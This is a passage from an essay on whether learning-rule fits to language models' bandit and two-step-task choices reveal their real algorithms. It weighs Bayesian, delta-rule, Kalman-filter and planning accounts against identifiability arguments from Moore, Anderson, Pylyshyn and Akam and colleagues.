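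Training doesn't guarantee the Bayesian result, though. When Feder and Urbanke hid which labels belonged together, two-layer transformers did no better than a predictor that ignores the pairing, and only eight-layer transformers with more training came close to the ideal. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) treats it as an important open question whether trained networks approach the Bayesian solution or mostly work in another way that Bayesian theory describes badly. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, reproduce a known case of networks departing from their training optimum. If the training tasks come from a fixed list, the best strategy is to memorize the list. Once the list is long enough, transformers instead predict as if the task could be anything from the wider family the list came from.

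For language models the argument is weaker still. They are first trained to predict the next token, so the ideal response to a prompt about slot machines is to continue the text as its likely author would. That could mean good play, or the play of a character in a story about gambling. Later training for helpfulness and problem solving probably shifts the ideal toward good play, but nobody can write down the resulting distribution of tasks as Feder and Urbanke could for their coins.

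### A reward that drifts

The as-if view is easiest to see in a case where the ideal learner turns out to be a delta rule. Suppose a machine's payouts vary around some average, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The learner has an estimate $m$ of the average, and the variance $P$ expresses its uncertainty about that estimate. After a payout $r$, Bayes's rule gives the new estimate

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + \frac{P}{P+\sigma^2}\,(r - m)$$

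This assumes bell-shaped distributions throughout. The difference in brackets is a prediction error, and the fraction in front of it is a learning rate. The learner learns more from each payout when its uncertainty is larger relative to the noise.

If the average never changes, every payout reduces $P$, and the learning rate shrinks toward zero. Now let the average take a small random step after every play, so that it follows a random walk. Each step adds to the uncertainty that the last payout removed. After a few plays the two effects balance, and the learning rate stops changing. This learner is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. Its final learning rate depends only on $\rho$, the variance of the random steps divided by the variance of the noise:

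$$\alpha = \frac{-\rho + \sqrt{\rho^2 + 4\rho}}{2}$$

| Drift variance ÷ noise variance | Final learning rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.62 |

With a ratio of one tenth and an initial uncertainty equal to the noise variance, the learning rates for the first seven payouts are 0.50, 0.38, 0.32, 0.30, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.27. After that, the learner effectively follows a delta rule with a fixed learning rate of 0.27.

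If a researcher fitted the delta rule to the choices of a player with these estimates, the fit would be excellent and the learning rate would be about 0.27. A realist would take this as the fraction by which the player corrects a stored value, which is how the Kalman filter as written works. But a player that recomputed a weighted sum of past payouts on each play would produce the same 0.27, because in both cases the number comes from the ratio of one tenth. It reflects how changeable the machine is, and any player that had become good at this game would show it.

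A delta rule with a constant learning rate matches the Kalman filter exactly only for a machine that the player observes on every trial. In a bandit, the player doesn't see payouts from the machine it skips, but that machine's average continues to drift. After ten skipped plays, the Kalman filter's learning rate for the machine's next payout is 0.58 rather than 0.27. The delta rule can't reproduce this increase, so even here its fit would have a systematic error that a researcher could look for.

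Researchers can also test directly whether the fitted learning rate reflects the task by changing the drift. If the rate moves from about 0.10 toward 0.62, the player is adapting as the ideal learner would. Behrens and colleagues reported in 2007 that people do raise their learning rates when the odds change more often. If a language model's rate stayed at 0.3 regardless of the drift, it would be hard to describe the model as solving the task well. The rate would then look more like a fixed trait of the model, though not necessarily a stored one.

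### A reward probability that stays fixed

In the bandit studies of language models by Schubert, Wang and their colleagues, the odds didn't drift. The ideal learner for fixed odds is Ortega and colleagues' coin predictor. If it begins with all probabilities equally likely, then after $n$ plays its estimate is the number of wins plus 1, divided by $n + 2$. One can also write this as a delta rule, but the $n$th outcome then has a learning rate of

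$$\alpha_n = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

On the three plays of machine F from the earlier worked run, the two rules give similar values:

| Play | Reward | Bayesian learning rate | Bayesian estimate | Delta rule with a rate of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.455 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.6185 |

The rules produce different updates on later plays. If both learners estimate 0.6 before the fiftieth play and the machine then pays nothing, the Bayesian learner lowers its estimate by about 0.01 and the delta-rule learner by 0.18.

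Fitting one constant learning rate to the Bayesian learner would still give a number, but it would be some average of the learner's rates over the game. The plain average of those rates is 0.10 over 24 outcomes and 0.04 over 100. The fitted value also depends on which choices are informative, so it needn't equal the plain average, but it too should fall as games get longer. If one researcher studied the learner in a short game and another studied it in a long one, they would report different learning rates and might conclude that the longer game had made it more cautious.

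Fitting the early and late plays separately would test whether a language model behaves like the ideal learner for fixed odds, whose learning rate falls over time. If the model's rate stays constant, anyone who defends an as-if reading by appealing to optimality has to say what the model is good at instead. It may act as if the odds could change, which would be sensible for a system that meets many kinds of games. Order effects are another test, because a learner that only counts wins and losses treats a win followed by a loss the same as a loss followed by a win.

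Neither ideal learner explains Claude's asymmetry, because both treat good and bad surprises alike. An as-if reader could point out that the meta-learned agents of Schubert and colleagues show the same asymmetry and still play well. A Bayes-optimal player considers both its estimates and what it could still learn about each machine. The delta rule with softmax has no term for the value of learning more, so the two fitted learning rates may partly reflect its effect. Testing this guess would require fitting the delta rule to a known optimal player.

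### What Mikulik and colleagues found in the networks' memory

The as-if view would be much less convincing if networks trained on such games contained the ideal learner's own variables. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, looked for these variables in recurrent networks, an older type that carries a memory state from one step to the next. They trained the networks on 20-step episodes of ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, chosen because the optimal solution to each is known.

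They first compared behavior. In the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the Bayesian agent the same observations and measured how much their predictions differed. In the bandit tasks, they compared the rewards earned, because different policies can be equally good. They found the two kinds of agent virtually indistinguishable, and separate training runs that started from different random weights converged on the same behavior.

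For the internal comparison, Mikulik and colleagues treated each agent as a machine that moves from state to state as inputs arrive. A Bayesian coin predictor's state is two numbers, its tallies of heads and tails, while the network's state is 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits. They ran both machines on the same inputs, compressed the network's state to the same number of dimensions as the Bayesian agent's, and trained a small additional network to translate the states of one machine into those of the other. They then checked whether the translated state was close to the real one, and whether the second machine produced the same output as the first when started from the translated state.

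Translating the network's states into the Bayesian agent's worked well, but translating in the other direction sometimes produced noticeably different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave a Bayesian predictor with the same tallies but might leave a network in two different states. Ortega and colleagues had expected something like this, because the training loss doesn't reward a minimal memory, and different training runs can produce different internal machines that make the same predictions.

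In the bandit tasks, the states of *untrained* networks often matched the Bayesian agent's about as well as those of trained networks did. A large random network tends to put each history into its own state, so a flexible translator can recover the tallies from it. Matching states are therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

Mikulik and colleagues say in their title that the agents "implement" Bayes-optimal agents, but it is unclear how much their result counts against the as-if view. The networks do retain the information that the ideal learner needs. But suppose one learner stores two wins and one loss, and another stores the estimate 0.6 and the fact that it has seen three outcomes. Either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so the test would treat the two learners as the same. Yet the first adds 1 to a tally after each play, while the second computes a prediction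 error and multiplies it by $1/(n+2)$. Realists and their critics argue about exactly this kind of difference. Mikulik and colleagues describe their method as a comparison at Marr's computational level, which seems right. Whether a translation between states is enough for a network to count as running an algorithm is a separate question.

### The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

Psychologists argued at length about explanations of this kind before anyone applied them to language models. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, criticized research that tries to explain behavior from rational principles alone, with no account of psychological processes or representations. They compared it to behaviorism, which also set mechanisms aside. Such research may describe behavior accurately, but it leaves out much of what psychologists want to know because it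 doesn't constrain the mechanism.

Bowers and Davis added a complaint about testability in 2012, in a paper called *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. A researcher who can choose the prior beliefs, the structure of the task and the payoffs after seeing the data can present almost any behavior as optimal. The drifting machine shows how serious this is. Solved for the drift ratio, the formula above becomes

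$$\rho = \frac{\alpha^2}{1-\alpha}$$

which gives a possible ratio for every learning rate between 0 and 1. If a language model's fitted rate is 0.6, one can say that it behaves ideally for a world in which the drift variance is 0.9 times the noise variance. If the rate is 0.1, the ratio is about 0.01. No result could have counted against the claim that the model is optimal for *some* drifting machine.

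Researchers can answer this objection well when they know the prior independently. Feder and Urbanke knew which sources their transformers had trained on, so they could calculate the ideal behavior before comparing the transformers with it, and the two could easily have differed. For a commercial language model, where the prior is unknown, I think Bowers and Davis are right unless the researcher fixes the assumed environment in advance or tests the same assumption in new games.

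Among the other replies to Jones and Love, Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, denied that anyone holds the position under attack, arguing that Bayesian researchers care a great deal about algorithms, representations and comparing rival models. Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, took the realist view that Bayesian inference is one of the mechanisms by which children learn how causes work. Both replies defend Bayesian models by tying them to mechanism, so they are little help to someone who wants to use the models without making claims about mechanism.

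Baetu, Barberia and colleagues (2011), in *Maybe this old dinosaur isn't extinct*, sided with Jones and Love and doubted that Bayesian models could offer any insight into psychological processes. They preferred associative explanations, in which learners strengthen or weaken links between events. The delta rule began as an explanation of this kind, but it is also the steady-state form of the Kalman filter, so one psychologist can use the equation to describe the process and another can use it to describe the ideal solution.

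In 2015, Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman proposed a middle way, now known as resource-rational analysis. The researcher looks for the best algorithm that a system with limited time and memory could run, rather than the best possible behavior. This narrows the candidate mechanisms. An animal that can hold only one number per option might do well with a constant learning rate, because it then needn't remember how often it has tried each option. A language model gains little from this saving because its prompt contains the whole choice history, but its number of layers limits how many steps it can take in one pass. A constant learning rate would therefore need a different justification in a language model than in the animal. The proposal adds assumptions about limits on computation to those about the environment, and a researcher who chooses these limits after seeing the data is again open to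 Bowers and Davis's complaint.

Colombo and Seriès took the position closest to the as-if view in their 2012 paper *Bayes in the Brain*. Their main example was how people combine the senses, for instance when they judge an object's size by sight and touch. People give more weight to the more reliable sense, much as a Bayesian model predicts. Colombo and Seriès argued that this success doesn't justify concluding that the brain carries out Bayesian inference, and that researchers should use such models as tools for predicting behavior and organizing data about it.

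Researchers who take the as-if view of language models accept that a fitted model does not constrain the mechanism, which limits what they can claim. Wang and colleagues could still report that DeepSeek's choices respond slowly to new rewards, which is useful to anyone who relies on its decisions. But they could not present the fit as evidence of DeepSeek's strategy, because many strategies would produce the same slow response.

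## The case that choices alone cannot identify an algorithm

Someone who takes the as-if view can stop at observing that DeepSeek responds slowly to new rewards. The skeptic agrees with the realist that DeepSeek also uses some definite procedure to pick a planet from the choice history, and that the delta rule may describe that procedure correctly. But the skeptic argues that the choices can't show whether it does, because other procedures would produce the same choices.

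### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

The argument is older than language models. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore published *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, about an experimenter with a sealed box that has a finite number of internal states. Each button press moves the box to a new state, which determines what the box displays. The experimenter can press buttons in any order for any length of time but can't open the box.

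Some boxes with different insides behave identically in every such experiment. For example, a bandit player might repeat a choice that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't. One box could do this with two states, "play F next" and "play J next". Another could have four states, one for each combination of last choice and last outcome, and compute the next choice from these when it plays. If they start in matching states, the two boxes make the same choices for any sequence of rewards.

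Moore proved that, among all boxes that behave the same way, essentially only one has the fewest states, as long as every state can be reached from every other. In the example, it is the two-state box. An experimenter can therefore learn which histories the box has to treat differently. But the box being tested may have more states than the smallest one, and pressing its buttons cannot show whether it does.

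He also proved that for any box and any finite experiment on it, a different box would have given the same results, even though some further experiment would tell the two apart. So an experimenter who knows nothing about a box in advance can never be sure of having identified it. Someone who knows an upper limit on the box's number of states can identify the smallest box that behaves the same way.

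These results are about deterministic boxes. At temperature zero, a language model with a limited prompt length is roughly such a box. A delta-rule player with softmax chooses probabilistically, so researchers have to estimate its choice probabilities from a limited number of plays, which makes its algorithm harder to identify.

### Anderson's trade between representation and process

John Anderson made a similar argument in psychology, where researchers disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as sets of abstract statements. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), he wrote that behavior could not settle the question because nobody can test a representation by itself. A theory makes predictions only when it also specifies how the mind encodes a stimulus, processes the encoded form, and turns the result into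 a response. Anyone who changes the representation can change these processes to keep the predictions the same.

His proof is short. Let $T$ be a step in the original theory, which turns one internal state into the next, and let $f$ translate each state of that theory into a state of the rival. The rival can then use the step

$$T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}$$

which means translating back, taking the original step and translating forward again. Its responses are the same. Since its steps correspond one to one with the original steps, it can also match response times, provided that it works fast enough to fit in the translations.

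Anderson pointed out that the recipe only proves that some suitable process exists, and that there is often a more direct one. The rival then doesn't have to run the original theory in disguise, which looks like cheating. In his main example, people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. A theory with pictures turns the picture upright in small steps. In a theory with statements, the recipe would rebuild the picture, turn it a little and convert it back into statements. This changes only one recorded angle, so the process could change that angle directly.

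Two Bayesian learners for fixed odds are related in the same way. One stores a tally of wins and losses, and the other stores an estimate and a count. Under the recipe, the first learner would compute an estimate from its tally, correct it by a prediction error and convert it back into a tally, but it can simply add 1 to its wins or losses.

The proof requires the rival to distinguish every pair of situations that the original theory distinguishes, so mimicry sometimes works in only one direction. A player who can consult the whole choice history can imitate one who keeps a running value, but a player who keeps only a running value, at any realistic precision, can't imitate one who notices that machine F pays on every third play. Language models always have the whole history in the prompt, so any learning rule that psychologists fit to their choices has a rival that stores nothing between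 plays and recomputes everything from the prompt.

### Three ways to reach 0.6185

For the delta rule, this rival is the weighted sum of past rewards, which gave the same 0.6185 as the step-by-step updates in the worked run. After $t$ plays of a machine with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_t$, its general form is

$$V_t = (1-\alpha)^t\,V_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha(1-\alpha)^{t-i}\,r_i$$

The weights add up to 1, so this is a weighted average, which transformers compute routinely. For each position in the prompt, attention scores the earlier positions, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Simple scores are enough for a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3. The line for the $i$th play of F gets $0.357 \times i$, where 0.357 is $-\ln 0.7$, and a position that supplies the starting value gets 1.204, which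 is $-\ln 0.3$.

| Position | Score | Weight | Reward or starting value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.204 | 0.343 | 0.5 | 0.1715 |
| Play 1 | 0.357 | 0.147 | 1 | 0.147 |
| Play 2 | 0.713 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Play 3 | 1.070 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to 0.6185. The same scores work for a game of any length. The network never subtracts an expectation from a reward, and it doesn't carry the total over to the next play, when it reads the whole list again.

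Not every rereading network would match the delta rule, though. In the delta rule, the rewards from F lose weight only when the player chooses F again. If an attention step scored lines by their position in the prompt, and six plays of J came between the second and third plays of F, the third reward from F would have a weight of 0.78 instead of 0.3. Researchers could detect this difference in the choices. To match the delta rule exactly, the network first has to count the plays of each machine.

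The exact version is a problem for the realist because it assigns the same probability to every choice as the delta rule does. It also has the same two parameters, so the two have the same BIC, and the formula that Schubert and colleagues used would give each of them a probability of 0.5, whether Claude made 96 choices or a million. Realists assume that the delta rule would probably fit badly if the network worked in some other way, but it would fit perfectly if the network ran the exact version.

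A third player reaches 0.6185 only on average. Instead of adding up the rewards, it recalls one of them at random, using the same weights as probabilities, and treats that reward as the value of F. It therefore values F at 1 with probability 0.447, at 0.5 with probability 0.343 and at 0 with probability 0.21. People may do something similar. In 2017, Bornstein and colleagues reported that a model that samples individual past outcomes predicted people's choices better than a delta rule did.

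Sampling measurably affects the choices. If J is worth 0.5 and the inverse temperature is 5, the delta-rule player picks F with probability 0.64 and the sampling player with probability 0.60, a difference that is hard to detect in a short game. When the inverse temperature is 50, the delta-rule player picks F more than 99% of the time and the sampling player only about 62% of the time, because it still sometimes recalls the loss. The sampling player's choices also depend on how much a machine's payouts vary. It chooses about as reliably as the delta-rule player if F always pays 0.6, but much more erratically if F pays 1 or 0 and averages 0.6. At temperature zero, a language model has no obvious source of randomness with which to sample its memories.

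Networks sometimes solve learning tasks by unfamiliar methods. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer to find rewards in small grids and branching mazes, given a record of another agent's exploration. It often needed to see the reward only once. Ordinary value learners trained on the same record did worse, so behavior was enough here to rule out one familiar algorithm.

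When Fang and Rajan blocked the final position's attention to the steps along the route through the maze, the network still chose correctly, which suggests that it wasn't planning the route. It seems to have marked the lines of the record that lie on the path to the reward as it read them, then looked up the marks when it had to choose. Fang and Rajan note that earlier researchers had inferred planning from the behavior of similar networks, and allow that planning may emerge in other settings. The tasks are less like a bandit than would be ideal, but the results show that networks can choose by methods other than the textbook algorithms. Apparent planning in the two-step task could likewise come from some other method.

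### Equivalence of process

Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued for abstract statements in the imagery debate, didn't accept that psychologists should settle for matching behavior. Two programs are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also get there by the same process. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter on how to establish strong equivalence, argued that psychologists have more to go on than the final answers, and listed several kinds of evidence:

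- *Intermediate states.* People who think aloud may mention a subtotal, which shows that the process has at least that step. Silence shows little, since people leave steps out, and they also make up steps afterwards.
- *Time and effort.* Two processes may give the same answers but slow down in different ways as the problem grows. Pylyshyn called processes that match in this respect complexity-equivalent.
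- *Errors.* Researchers who studied children's subtraction mistakes found that they had to assume a large number of detailed rules to explain what looked like random slips.

Reaction-time evidence does not transfer well to transformers. A transformer runs the same layers for every token it produces, and for a prompt of a given length it does the same amount of arithmetic however hard the choice is. Ku and colleagues list reaction times among the tools for studying people but not among those for studying AI systems. Some language models write out reasoning of varying length before they answer, but Wang and colleagues ruled this out by limiting the reply to one token.

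Memory limits are also less useful for identifying a language model's algorithm. A person who has to remember a phone number while playing may fall back on a simpler strategy, and psychologists can learn from which strategies people still use. A language model's prompt contains an exact record of every play. Researchers can make the prompt longer, but this makes reading harder for any procedure that starts from the prompt, including one that builds up a running value.

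The number of layers in a transformer, however, limits how many updates it can make in sequence. In a given layer, a position can use only what other positions computed in earlier layers. If a network literally corrects the value after play 1 to get the value after play 2, and so on, each update needs at least one more layer. The largest version of Llama 2 has 80 layers, so it couldn't make 99 such updates in a row before choosing at play 100. It could combine neighboring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which would take about seven rounds, but that is also a different algorithm. The weighted sum needs one attention step once the plays have been counted.

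Evidence from errors therefore does carry over, at least in part. A network that makes one update per layer should break down or change its method when the game gets too long, whereas one that computes a weighted sum need not. But errors need careful interpretation. GPT-4's mistakes in counting 29 letters, for instance, probably have more to do with how rare that number is in text than with how the network counts.

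How far any of this answers Anderson is disputed. His proof covers response times too, because a theorist can always assume that the rival model's steps take as long as needed to match the data. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, a philosophical paper on such evidence, argues that measures of processing time can't choose between models unless the models' states correspond to kinds of brain states, and that psychologists must therefore study the brain at the same time. Anderson accepted that physiological data could settle the matter but thought decisive data unlikely. Researchers can record every internal state of an open language model, but several explanations of those states may still fit. Ku and colleagues note that behavior is often the only evidence outsiders have about closed models.

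### What counts as simple

When two accounts fit equally well, most scientists prefer the simpler one. The BIC doesn't distinguish them here, since it counts parameters and both players have two. The realist would presumably say that keeping one number per machine and adjusting it after each reward is simpler than going over the whole list every time.

For an animal, updating one number is simpler than keeping a list, because the animal has to store whatever it uses and one number takes less memory. But Pylyshyn insisted that no description of a process is neutral, because every algorithm presumes a functional architecture, the set of basic operations that the system provides. A computer that can fetch any item by its name can look things up in a table in one step, while a machine that stores its symbols on one long tape would first have to imitate the fetching. Transformers have an operation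 for weighted sums over the prompt, but chaining many updates is awkward for them, so rereading the list is probably the simpler algorithm for long games.

Anderson had already found that such criteria can conflict. Parsimony favored a single abstract code for pictures and words, since one set of laws could cover both. Efficiency favored separate codes, because well-designed systems tend to have special formats for the kinds of information they handle often. Criteria for a language model should reflect which procedures training tends to produce, and these needn't be the ones that a psychologist or an engineer finds simple.

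### Equal fit and equal probability

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem doesn't support his conclusions. He criticized, among other fallacies, the idea that a model deserves as much credibility as another if it can account for the data behind the other. In a talk, Pylyshyn (1988, *Rules and Representations*) objected that a good fit by some rival that nobody has formulated doesn't make a question inherently undecidable. The rereading player is a better rival than an unformulated one because its scores are known exactly.

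Anderson thought that models could still be tested despite his argument. If an experiment refutes a model, it also refutes every other model that makes the same predictions, so the result is informative even if the model isn't unique. Similarly, a good fit for the delta rule is evidence against models in which players choose at random, repeat themselves out of habit or sample single memories, wherever these models predict the choices less well.

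Bayes's rule shows how much a good fit supports a particular algorithm. Suppose that, before seeing any choices, a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 to the realist's algorithm, which keeps a running value, 0.3 to the equivalent weighted sum, and 0.5 to everything else. If the delta rule then fits the choices well enough to rule out everything else, the probability of the running value rises to 0.4 and that of the weighted sum to 0.6. The good fit has doubled the probability of the running value, but the weighted sum is still one and a half times as probable, and more choices of any kind won't change that ratio.

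## Whether planning-like choices show planning in the two-step task

Collecting more choices can't distinguish two algorithms whose predicted probabilities are identical for every choice. But many algorithms predict different choice probabilities in some situations, and a well-designed game can make those situations common. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the best-known game of this kind, the two-step task, to distinguish two ways of learning from reward. A model-free learner tracks how much reward each action has brought. A model-based learner uses a learned model of where each action leads to calculate the action's value from the reward it could get there. The two are hard to distinguish in an ordinary bandit task, because each choice leads directly to a reward.

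### Ships, planets and rare landings

Daw and colleagues used Tibetan characters and colored boxes, but later versions often tell a story about space travel. The player chooses a ship to planet X or planet Y, and it lands on the intended planet on 70% of trips and on the other one on 30%. On each planet, the player chooses one of two aliens to trade with and receives either treasure or junk. The landing odds stay fixed, but each alien's chance of giving treasure drifts in small random steps between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

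Suppose the player takes ship X, lands on planet Y by accident and gets treasure there. A model-free learner credits the ship it took, so it becomes more likely to take ship X again. A model-based learner credits planet Y and becomes less likely to take ship X again, because ship Y usually flies there.

Some numbers show how large the difference is. Give everything a starting value of 0.5, set the learning rate to 0.3 and the inverse temperature to 5, and let each planet have only one alien. The model-free learner raises the value of ship X to 0.65, leaves ship Y at 0.5, and repeats ship X with probability 0.68. The model-based learner raises the value of planet Y to 0.65 and computes

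$$V(\text{ship X}) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.65 = 0.545$$
$$V(\text{ship Y}) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.65 = 0.605$$

It repeats ship X with probability 0.43. The probability of repeating the first choice is called the stay probability, and the same arithmetic gives it for all four things that can happen on a trip:

| Landing | Outcome | Model-free | Model-based | Mixture, $w$ = 0.39 |
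|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Treasure | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Rare | Treasure | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Common | Junk | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Rare | Junk | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Only the outcome affects whether the model-free learner repeats its first-stage choice, but for the model-based learner, a rare landing reverses the outcome's effect. This interaction between landing and outcome is the usual signature of model-based learning.

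The last column comes from the hybrid model, in which a learner computes both kinds of value and mixes them:

$$Q(\text{ship}) = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}}(\text{ship}) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}(\text{ship})$$

With a mixing weight $w$ of 0 the learner is purely model-free and with 1 purely model-based. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stripped-down version with three parameters: the learning rate, the inverse temperature and $w$. The model that Daw and colleagues fitted has a few more. One of them, $\lambda$, sets how the model-free part learns. After a trade, the value of the ship changes by

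$$\alpha\,\big[\,V - Q(\text{ship}) + \lambda\,(r - V)\,\big]$$

where $V$ is the value of the chosen alien before the trade. With $\lambda = 1$ the ship learns directly from the treasure, as in the table. With $\lambda = 0$ it learns only from how promising the alien looked.

Seventeen people played 201 trials each. Treasure made them more likely to repeat their first choice, and the interaction was also clear, so they showed both signatures. The median mixing weight was 0.39, and half of them had weights between 0.29 and 0.59.

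Daw and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. In people whose choices had a higher fitted $w$, prediction errors in the ventral striatum, a region that receives dopamine, were also more model-based. The realist therefore has a measurement of $w$ that doesn't come from choices, though the correlation was modest and there were only 17 participants. The scans also complicated the picture of two separate learners, because the striatal signal was supposed to be purely model-free but reflected a mixture too.

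### How a model-free player can pass as a planner

Four years later, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated players whose algorithms they knew and checked how the standard analysis classified them. In the original task, planning brings almost no extra reward. A model-based player with the best possible parameters got treasure on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free player on 55.8%, against 50% for a player who chose at random throughout. People will plan anyway if researchers explain the task to them, but animals tend to give up and keep picking the same option.

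Researchers who work with animals therefore make the good and bad options more different. The reduced version that Akam and colleagues studied raises the chance of the common landing to 80%, removes the second choice, and gives one planet an 80% chance of treasure and the other 20%. The planets swap these chances every 50 trials. A planner now does better than a model-free player, finding treasure on 64.9% of trials rather than 59.4%.

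But in this version the model-free player also showed the interaction. Because the player learned without using the landing, the interaction must have come from the estimates it already had before the trip. The table shows how often each event follows the better ship (the one that usually flies to the richer planet) and the worse ship.

| Event | After the better ship | After the worse ship |
|---|---|---|
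| Common landing, treasure | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Rare landing, treasure | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Common landing, junk | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Rare landing, junk | 0.16 | 0.04 |

A rare landing that yields treasure is four times as likely with the worse ship. Players take the worse ship mostly when they value the two about equally, which also makes them more likely to switch next time, whatever they learn from the trip. The same reasoning applies to the other rows, and together they produce the pattern expected of a planner. In the original task, landings and payouts are so random that the effect nearly disappears. Akam and colleagues could barely detect it with 100,000 simulated trials, and they don't think it undermines the studies of people.

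They also confirmed that a correction proposed earlier works. It adds a variable to the analysis that records whether the player had just taken the better ship. With this variable, the false interaction disappeared for the model-free player, but the real planner kept about two thirds of its interaction.

Two other players passed even the corrected analysis. The *reward-as-cue* player treats the last trip as one of four signals (treasure or junk, on planet X or Y) and learns by model-free updating which ship to take after each. It ends up with a fixed habit. After treasure, it takes the ship with the same letter as the planet it just visited, and after junk, it takes the other ship. This player does not predict where a ship will land, but it switches ships after a rare landing with treasure, as a planner would. It also earned more than the ordinary model-free players. Only the last trip affects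 its choices, so researchers can detect it by checking whether earlier trips also have an effect.

The *latent-state* player is harder to tell apart from a planner. It assumes that the world is always in one of two hidden states, with either planet X or planet Y richer, and that the state occasionally flips. After each trip it updates the probability of each state by Bayes's rule, then takes the ship that goes with the more probable state. The link from state to ship is a fixed habit, which the player had already learned when the simulation started. If the player starts undecided and finds treasure on Y, its probability that Y is richer rises to 0.8, and a second treasure there raises it to about 0.94.

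This player's choices depend on several earlier trips, and more on recent ones, much as a planner's do. In the reduced task it earned as much as the planner. Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both models, since each model fitted its own simulated choices better. The differences in fit were small, particularly in the original task, and they came from far more trials than any experiment with people provides. A real participant's choices would also match neither model exactly.

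Akam and colleagues recommend three remedies. The first is to limit training, because a player needs to see many swaps before it can learn these habits. They trust most existing results on people because people play about 200 trials and know the structure of the task in advance. The second is to look at brain activity, since choices may not be enough. The third is to occasionally reverse the transitions, so that ship X starts flying mostly to planet Y. A fixed habit such as "after treasure on Y take ship Y" then stops working, while a planner only has to learn the new routes.

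They count a player as planning, or model-based, if it predicts the next state from the action it is considering. The latent-state player doesn't do this, yet they describe its hidden states as a kind of world model. They also see model-free and model-based learning as ends of a spectrum, so some of the disagreement over whether a player "really" plans is about where on that spectrum planning starts.

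### How a planner can pass as model-free

Dezfouli and Balleine argued that the opposite mistake is also possible, because people who seem model-free on this task may be planning with whole sequences of actions. A player might choose "ship X, then the left alien" as one unit and carry it out wherever the ship lands. If the sequence ends in treasure, the player's model links the whole sequence to treasure, so planning favors it next time. The player then repeats ship X even after a rare landing, as a model-free learner would.

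Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, showed that a planner that chooses whole sequences of actions can look model-free if it represents a trip as having only two endings, treasure and no treasure, each of which a sequence reaches with some probability. They then ran a version of the task with payoffs from −5 to 5. A separate ending for each payoff would require eleven endings and 44 probabilities, so it is more natural to treat each planet and alien as its own ending. A sequence planner that does this no longer looks model-free. Participants still showed the model-free signature, along with clear evidence that they chose whole sequences. People seem to use both model-free learning and action sequences, which the original task couldn't separate.

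In 2020, Feher da Silva and Hare questioned whether people's choices reflect a mixture of model-based and model-free learning. When they gave people more detailed instructions, choices became mostly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. They also showed that a player who only plans, but with a mistaken model of the task, can look like a mixture of the two learners, and they found evidence that many participants had misunderstood the task. For such a player, a mixing weight of 0.39 would reflect the misunderstanding rather than the contributions of two systems. A language model gets its description of the task entirely from the prompt, so a study that reports a mixing weight for one should check that the weight stays similar when the prompt is clearer.

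### A trained network with a planner's signature

The question is sharper for networks than for people, because researchers know how the networks were trained. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network as a meta-learned agent, using a model-free method that adjusted its weights according to reward. After training, the agent played with its weights fixed.

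In one version of the two-step task, each first-stage choice led to its common second state 75% of the time, and there was no choice to make at the second stage. One second state gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. Which one was better changed at random from game to game, but the transition probabilities stayed the same. Each game lasted ten trials. The network's stay probabilities showed a perfect model-based pattern, and it performed at chance when it received no information about rewards.

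A model-free training method had thus produced choices that count as planning under the standard analysis. Wang and colleagues concluded that the learning procedure inside a network can differ sharply from the one that trained it. They did not claim that their network plans, and wrote that they suspect it works in the way Akam and colleagues had warned about.

Their suspicion seems reasonable, since the task suits the reward-as-cue habit almost perfectly. The transitions never changed, so training could have built the rule "reward in the second state, so take the first action" into the weights. A player that follows this habit and remembers only the last trial picks the better action 90% of the time. It would earn 0.66 per trial, compared with 0.70 for a player that knows which state is better, and show the same perfect pattern.

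The same paper includes a test of the delta rule that is relevant to the realist's case. The network played a two-armed bandit whose odds changed slowly in some games and quickly in others. Delta-rule fits gave higher learning rates for the games with faster changes, as they should for a player that adapts to its task. However, adding a parameter for random lapses improved the fit for the network but not for a simulated player that used the delta rule. The researchers took this as a sign that the network's algorithm was not exactly a delta rule.

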